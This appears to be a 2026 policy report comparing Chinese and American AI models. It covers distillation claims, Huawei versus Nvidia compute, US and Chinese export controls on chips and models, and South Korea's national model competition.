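A model's behaviour also does not settle whether its developer trained it on another model's answers. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, which could be because Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers or because it learned from the large amount of text written by Claude that is now on the web.

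The Decoder sees K3's poor results on hacking tests as a possible sign that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples, and a model trained on them would do well at coding and badly at attacks. That explanation fits the evidence, but K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became much better at building attacks a month later, so a Chinese developer can evidently make large gains in a field where American companies try to withhold their models' answers.

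The scaling01 article looks for signs of distillation in how fast models have improved. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. The author concedes that this is a weak test, because catching up may be easier than leading and Chinese developers may have concentrated on the skills the index measures.

Experts therefore disagree about how much distillation helps. Anthropic says that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and Lambert does not consider it crucial. Anthropic knows the most about the queries, but that gives it little advantage in judging how much they helped. It also supports export controls on chips, and if Chinese developers'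 apparent success under those controls came from innovation alone, that would be an argument against the controls.

### Chips and data centres

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's November report, estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

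Epoch estimated how much power the computers can use by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite photographs, which indicate how much heat the buildings can get rid of. It then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. By this estimate, three buildings in operation hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. To compare sites, Epoch converts all chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5.

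The Horinger campus has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about 13% of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives for the Colossus 2 site. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while Colossus 2 is on course to reach 1.8 million a year earlier.

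China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips use it inefficiently. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing as Horinger from each megawatt and each dollar of construction cost.

A comparison of single sites does not measure the two countries' total compute. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips they bought legally, rented abroad or got from smugglers. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and had used others in Thailand. The GB300 is far more powerful than anything Huawei makes.

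Huawei's total output is a better measure of what China could do without Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The full report from Epoch AI gives Huawei's output as 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei's share would be at most 6%.

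Memory is the tightest limit. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Chinese factories are only beginning to make them in volume. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects that supply to run out this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 would use domestic high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, so they suit a narrower range of work. If Huawei had to rely on domestic high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

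Chip manufacturing is another limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes chips for Huawei, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can for Nvidia. Huawei compensates by connecting thousands of chips into one system. This setup suits mixture-of-experts models fairly well, since the experts can be spread across many chips and the messages between them are small.

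Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because of demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China can put up the building for a one-gigawatt data center much faster than it can make the chips to fill it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's efficiency, filling a building that size would take more than half of Huawei's production for 2026.

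### Training, experiments and users

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 put its training at 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the earlier research and experiments, which usually cost more than the training run itself. News reports often treat the cost of one training run as the full cost of a model.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers. They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's total spending on research compute from the companies' IPO documents. They then estimated the cost of the final training runs from model size and chip rental prices.

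| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Neither Chinese company spends most of its research compute on final training runs. A company that could copy everything from the frontier would do so, because it would need few experiments. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but much of the difference comes from its video generator, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training costs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes Hailuo's research costs. With three companies and wide margins of error, the comparison can neither confirm nor rule out a large saving from following the frontier.

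The chip shortage may do the most damage here. A Chinese developer can get enough chips for one large training run, and K3's size shows that Moonshot could. It has more difficulty running the hundreds of smaller experiments needed to design the next model.

Serving users also takes compute, and the more popular a model is, the more it takes. Shortly after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, saying it wanted to keep its capacity for existing ones. A company short of compute has to choose between earning money from its current model and developing the next one. Open weights ease the shortage a little, since customers with their own chips can run the model themselves.

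Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them. A copy of a model can answer questions on a modest group of chips, and a fault affects only some users. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to exchange results continually, so slow connections or immature software can hold up the whole run. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia.

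TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. This frees Nvidia chips for other work, but V4.1-Flash is a small model by current standards, and DeepSeek's statement was only about serving.

Claims about training on Chinese chips are harder to assess. A team led by Huawei says it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That is a much smaller job than training the model from scratch. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right,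 Chinese chips can now support large training runs, but there are still too few chips for many such runs.

### Will the lag grow or close?

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. The forecast therefore depends on the restrictions working and on Chinese developers not finding enough chips or new methods to compensate.

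A nine-month lag would not be a dramatic change. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months, and one long interval between Chinese releases could push the lag to nine for a few weeks. A lasting rise would require Chinese models to improve more slowly than the frontier. If the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year and Chinese models gain 12, as they did between R1 and K3, the lag grows by one month every seven months. At that rate, it would take 21 months to grow from six months to nine. For the lag to reach nine months within a year, Chinese progress would have to slow to about 10.5 points a year.

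Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes a similar but more cautious view. It tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same so far, and that this is why the capability gap has too. It considers the lag unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies cannot match under export controls. After that, the outcome depends on Chinese chip production, smuggling, rented compute and American policy, which are all hard to predict. The essay quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who has said that the gap may be widening.

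Extending recent trends gives the opposite forecast. The scaling01 article fitted a curve to each country's scores on the Artificial Analysis index in July and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027. This assumes that both countries keep to their recent pace and that the index keeps measuring the same things. Artificial Analysis has already replaced the tests, and the new ones widened the gap. The article also expresses doubt about the result, and the same method applied to the ECI showed no crossover.

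The author also suspected that American developers were holding back stronger models, and predicted that talk of China catching up would end once those developers released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have set new ECI records, which supports the prediction so far.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) was also too optimistic by this measure. It forecast that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but none matched that year's GPT-5 on the ECI until April 2026. It argued more convincingly that the American advantage in chips would matter even if the models were equally good. A country with more compute can run more copies of its models and serve more users.

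A large supply of foreign chips would make parity more plausible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026, based on Epoch's figures. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could also help, if Chinese developers found it first or copied it quickly.

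AI that does AI research could widen the capability gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. A company with better models and more chips can run more automated researchers, and so improve its next model faster. In April, Epoch judged this effect noticeable but modest and expected it to grow within a few years.

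## American and Chinese controls on chips, models and technology

The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also required them for two of Anthropic's models. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including its largest models. The two governments define exporting a model differently. The American order applied even to foreigners who only used a model over the internet, while the Chinese draft covers transfers of the model itself but not online use.

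### American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. At about that time, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* Since October 2023, the main test has been a chip's total processing performance:

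total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The United States requires a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scores 4,800 or more on total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The company designed the weaker H20, which scores just under 2,400, for Chinese customers.

American policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. That summer the Trump administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS began to consider some more powerful chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, but the newer B200, which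 scores about 36,000, does not. The rule also caps sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

The GB300 servers that the White House accused Moonshot of acquiring are too powerful to qualify for export even under the January rule. If the accusation is true, it is evidence of poor enforcement, but little evidence of whether the limits are set at the right level.

Companies can also rent chips abroad and use them remotely. BIS has long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items.

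The Trump administration has also set aside two broader rules. The first, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most of the world and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The second, which BIS issued on 29 September 2025, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. China responded ten days later with controls on rare earths and batteries that covered some goods made outside China, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The administration then suspended the subsidiary rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025).

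The United States has moved towards tighter controls on chipmaking machines. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allies' controls on this equipment into line with American ones. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen city trade office (深圳市商务发展促进中心), noted the vote.

### Measures against distillation

After the White House accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5, senior officials said they would investigate Chinese AI companies and might impose sanctions for theft of American intellectual property. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), replied on 27 July that it opposed sanctions based on "groundless pretexts".

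Export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation, because a company can distil a model through an ordinary customer account. If using a model remotely is not an export, a Chinese developer that distils an American model this way breaks the supplier's terms of service but not necessarily American export law. Sanctions could cut the developer off from American chips and cloud services, but they could not recall weights it had already published.

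The June order on Anthropic's models relied on a much wider definition of an export, under which BIS could require a licence for every answer an American model sent to a user in China. BIS could then use export controls against distillation, but American developers would have to establish their customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not do at short notice.

### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

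Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted companion, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

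The order made no exceptions by country, so every American ally lost access to Fable 5. This included Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic later said their report had prompted the order. In its first statement, the company said the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that recalling every model with such a narrow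 weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a general rule. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence users. Mayer Brown found three things in the order that were new or unprecedented:

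- It treated an AI model as a controlled item.
- It treated online access to the model as an export.
- It used a regulation tied to countries such as China and Russia to justify a requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its powers.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff to have Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described Lutnick's letter as the start of a regime in which the government controls frontier releases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models,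 according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Foreign organisations had to wait longer than American ones for Mythos 5. Anthropic could release the model to American organisations at once, but still had to arrange its international partners' access with the US government, MLex reported in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

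The order is also relevant to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 was switched off for about half of the 37 days between its release and K3's. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it had less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them before K3's launch.

### The Washington debate after Kimi K3

K3 came out 16 days after the order ended. Chow reports that the release left Washington to decide how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

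The main argument for tighter chip controls is that Huawei's output falls far short of Nvidia's, so large sales of Nvidia chips could give China far more compute than it can make for itself. Axios describes extensive networks that smuggle Nvidia chips into China, so supporters of controls can also argue that smuggling helps explain K3 and that the rules need better enforcement.

The average lag has not grown since 2023 and may have shrunk slightly, which is awkward for supporters of the controls. The controls may still have kept the lag from shrinking further, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They could also matter more in future, as American companies open data centres that China cannot match.

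Opponents argue that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience and gives programmers a reason to write software for its chips. DeepSeek, for example, had to adapt its software to Huawei chips to serve V4.1-Flash on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

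China was trying to replace foreign chips before the 2022 export controls, and it has kept doing so even when Washington has relaxed its rules. In August 2025, after the United States had agreed to license the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. The argument that controls push China toward self-reliance is also much weaker for chipmaking machines than for finished chips. Refusing to sell chips increases demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can supply fewer of them if the machines are restricted too.

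A third group wants American developers to release better open-weight models and compete for users abroad. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models, partly because they could become standard around the world. The best evidence for this position is that developers already make heavy use of cheap Chinese models such as V4.1-Flash. Axios points out that restricting Chinese models could protect American companies at home but cost them users elsewhere.

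This approach fits well with chip controls but badly with the June order. That order stopped the sale of a closed model because there was one way round its safeguards. The government could hardly then let the developer publish the model's weights, which would allow anyone to remove the safeguards altogether. Chinese developers could also build on an American open-weight model for free. The most likely compromise is to release models somewhat behind the frontier, but these would have to compete with Chinese models that are only about half a year behind it.

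The narrower gap therefore weakened the case for controlling models more than the case for controlling chips. Keeping an American model from foreigners preserves an advantage only until Chinese developers match it. That advantage could be lasting if they were several years behind, but a lag of four to eight months mostly gives defenders time to repair their systems.

### China's draft controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET describes it as one of the country's three main export control lists. In the summer, the government began consulting Chinese companies about adding AI to the catalogue. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July.

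On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They proposed to ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

China's proposed export bans include AI that generates malicious code, the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents for defence or critical infrastructure. The restrictions cover some chip designs, AI that helps find software flaws, and models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

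Size is a crude test. DeepSeek's flagship, V4.1-Flash, is far below the threshold, so the draft would restrict it only if officials judged its capabilities world-leading.

In a statement published by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's commerce ministry gave security as its main reason for revising the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. It said that attackers could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that restrictions would help keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and pointed out that other major economies have similar controls.

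The security argument is convincing for malicious code but less so for chip design. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who give a more commercial reason. They say China now exports technology as well as importing it, and the controls are meant to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

The draft contains large exemptions for open models. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, so they do not affect K3's published weights. A developer would need a licence to publish a new restricted model, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the developer reports the release. It also promises automatic licences for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and for having chips made abroad. The promise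 on chips is a notable concession, because officials had asked companies in the summer whether to stop TSMC and other foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips from Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

An interim duty to register took effect on 16 October, a month before the comment period ended, and lasts until the final catalogue comes into force. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the commerce ministry who will receive it, where, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The duty applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers deals already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export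 Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics as stressing that export control does not usually mean an export ban.

Early experience supports him. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3, on 5 November. But registration only requires a company to supply information. The restrictions will begin with the final catalogue, and the ministry could make even automatic licences harder to get without changing the law.

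### What the controls mean for other countries

The table compares the American order with the rules China has proposed for restricted models. The American column describes the order while it was in force.

| Way of using a model abroad | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Restricted Chinese models, October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website, app or programming interface | Licence required | No licence |
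| Developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required | Automatic licence possible |
| Unpublished model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required | Licence required |
| Weights the developer has already published | None published | No licence |
| New open-weight release | None planned | Automatic licence |

A country that relies on closed American models can lose access to them within hours, as happened in June. The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to older models. It would have been much worse if hospitals or ministries had spent a year building their systems around Fable 5. South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned in August that export controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

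Open Chinese weights are a useful fallback because neither the American nor the Chinese government can withdraw a copy already on a country's own computers, but that copy does not improve. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights after K3, a country relying on K3 would have been about 17 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5.2 by November, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

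The Chinese government has said it will keep allowing open releases, and Chinese developers have commercial reasons to continue them. The government has also promised easier access to technology for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This could make access depend partly on a country's relations with China. Developers might also choose to stop publishing weights, for example if selling access became more profitable.

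A country that uses a Chinese model is still affected by American export controls. A model as large as K3 needs dozens of linked AI chips, and most countries would buy those from Nvidia. Since 2023 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced chips to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Huawei is not yet an alternative supplier, since it has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide.

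## South Korea's national model competition and its review

In June 2025, a year before the American order cut off Fable 5, South Korea's science ministry launched a knockout competition to build the country's own AI models. It offered public support for chips and data and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. By August 2026, the best entry scored about three-quarters as high as the world's leading model on the index the ministry was using. The ministry eliminated the team behind that entry the same month, and by late September it was unclear whether the competition would continue.

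### Five teams and a rule about independence

The Ministry of Science and ICT accepted proposals for the project, which Koreans call Dokpamo for short, from 20 June to 21 July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *15 Teams Including Naver, LG, and Kakao Join the Independent AI Model*. Fifteen consortia applied, and the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the startup Upstage and NC AI. It planned to cut the field in stages to two teams in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*.

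The Korea Times (2025) put the government's support at about 200 billion won ($136 million). According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the teams receive AI chips, jointly purchased training data, money to build and process their own data, and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company". For the second half of 2026, the ministry is providing each team with 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about 40 billion won per team to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). The teams can add their own chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, 1,000 B200s equal about 2,500 H100s, or 3% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

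The rules forbid teams from downloading a Chinese model and training it further, which would have been the quickest way to a high score. Digital Today reports that a team may use open-source designs as long as it starts from fresh weights and does all the training itself. The ministry wants South Korea to be able to improve its models at any time and control them in any situation. A team that started from Kimi K3 would have had a stronger model than any of the Korean entries, but would have depended on Moonshot for the most expensive part of the work.

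### The first cut, January 2026

The five teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, and the ministry announced the results on 15 January. Teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for those of 49 professional users. LG AI Research came first with 33.6, 31.6 and 25 points respectively.

The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. It dropped NC AI for its low benchmark score. Naver Cloud's score was good enough, but its model failed the independence rule. The model's technical report said that its video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into a form the model can process, used the weights of an existing open model unchanged.

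Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said this explanation came too late to count. He also promised to make the standard more specific, for example by giving more points to teams that do more of the training themselves. Other companies might reasonably have been unsure what borrowing was allowed.

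The ministry offered a vacant place to any capable company. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they were not interested, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Only two startups applied, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs (The Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*). Motif, which had applied unsuccessfully in 2025, won the place.

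### Why the ministry cut Motif

For the second evaluation, the ministry kept the 40/35/25 split but changed what went into it. The Artificial Analysis index now counted for 25 points and a benchmark from South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) for 15. A panel of 185 ordinary citizens joined the 49 professional users, who were heads of AI startups.

Artificial Analysis published its scores on 13 August. Motif 3 led with 47, followed by Upstage's Solar Open2 with 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 with 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 with 31 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). LG, which had been first in January, came last on this test. Five days later the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would continue and Motif would not.

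The table combines Motif's scores with the average and top scores the ministry released on 20 August, as listed in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Outside experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 (LG) |
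| Professional users | 15 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| General public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 (LG) |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) |

Motif won one part and came last in all the others. It fell furthest behind on user scores, where it was about 3.5 points below the average.

Motif filed a formal objection on 27 August. It wanted the ministry to explain why the benchmark results and the human judgements disagreed, and to reconsider its plans for the third round (유, 2026, *모티프테크놀로지스, 독파모 2차 평가에 이의제기···"기준·결과 공개해야"*). That evening the ministry published the total scores, which it had withheld until then. Upstage had scored 69.9 and LG 69.0, so Motif had missed third place by 3.2 points. The ministry dismissed the objection on 11 September and said it would explain its reasons later.

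Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the evaluation. In *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, Gachon University professor 이승현 (2026) defends the smaller gap as a sensible correction for an imprecise index. But the ministry seems to have just divided the index scores by four, without any special correction. Han (2026) calculates in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that a quarter of Motif's index score of 47 is 11.75, which is close to the 11.9 points it received.

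This simple conversion gave the index less influence on the results than a 25-point component would normally have. The best model in the world scored 63 in August, so it would have earned only about 16 of the 25 points, whereas every Korean team got at least 12.7 of the 15 points for the NIA benchmark. If the ministry had given Motif's 47 the full 25 points and scaled the other teams' scores to match, LG would have come last by about one point.

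One good reason not to rely on the index alone was that it tests models only in English, while a model for Korean hospitals and offices has to work well in Korean. A company can also train for a known test. Motif had bought a dataset related to the index, though it said it had done no special training to raise its score, and nobody found any wrongdoing. 이승현 also argues that users notice failures that tests miss, such as a model losing track of its instructions during a long task.

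The human judgements also had weaknesses. Ten experts decided 35 points through written assessments that nobody else could reproduce. Users may have been judging a model's website as much as the model itself. 박승희, an executive at a Korean data company, recommends recording the exact model version and system users tried, so that others can repeat the test (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

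The ministry could reasonably prefer a useful model to one with high benchmark scores. But its published target was about performance, and it eliminated the team closest to reaching that target.

### How the Korean models compare with Chinese ones

The same index allows a rough comparison with Chinese models. The Chinese scores below are from June and July, and the Korean scores are from August.

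| Model | Developer | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 43 |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 |

The gap between Motif 3 and V4 Pro may be smaller than the table shows. A preview of Motif 3 scored 44 in July, the same as V4 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each scored two points higher in August than in July, so some of Motif's later gain may be due to a small change in the index.

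In July Motif said it had narrowed the gap with the world's leading models to three to five months (서, 2026, *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*). That estimate is probably too optimistic. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If Motif 3 is about as good as V4 Pro, it was roughly a year behind when it came out. One index is not enough to show that the two models are equal, but Motif 3 would need to be much better than V4 Pro for the company's estimate to be right.

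The result was still impressive for a company with about 30 developers, which built Motif 3 in five months on about 700 government-supplied chips. The model has 314 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, and uses around 13 billion at a time. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion, more than twice as many as Motif 3, but scored 16 points lower.

Without Motif, the best remaining team was 20 points behind K3 instead of 10. All three remaining teams also scored below Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had replaced with K3.

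The Korean models do better on some tests designed for Korean needs. By LG AI Research's own figures, its K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, one based partly on Korean social standards and the other on geopolitically sensitive questions, compared with 89.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 71.3 for GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro Max. Such tests may matter more to a ministry or school than a few points on an English-language index.

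### What 95% means

The ministry has measured performance against leading models in at least two ways. In January, ten of the 40 benchmark points came from five tests that compared each team's model with a target the team had chosen. The Asia Business Daily reported that LG's main target was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. By LG's own assessment, its first K-EXAONE model reached 104% of the target. LG and Upstage both received all ten points.

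LG's target, Qwen3 235B, was behind the frontier. On Epoch's index, its reasoning version, released in July 2025, was about level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. A Korean model that matched it at the end of December was therefore about nine months behind the frontier. Ryu acknowledged in January that a gap with the best models remained, even though some companies had met or exceeded their targets.

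In August officials applied the 95% target to the Artificial Analysis index. The government said a model would need more than 57 points, according to Money Today. That threshold fits the July index, when Fable 5 led with 60 points. In August the leaders scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), and 95% of 63 is almost 60.

The same percentage sets a very different standard on other scales.

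| Scale | Leader | 95% of leader | A model with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 60 | 57 | Equals Kimi K3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, July 2026 | 160 | 152 | Trails the leader by eight points, or about seven months of progress |
| Arena, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,428 | Loses about 61% of comparisons with the leader |

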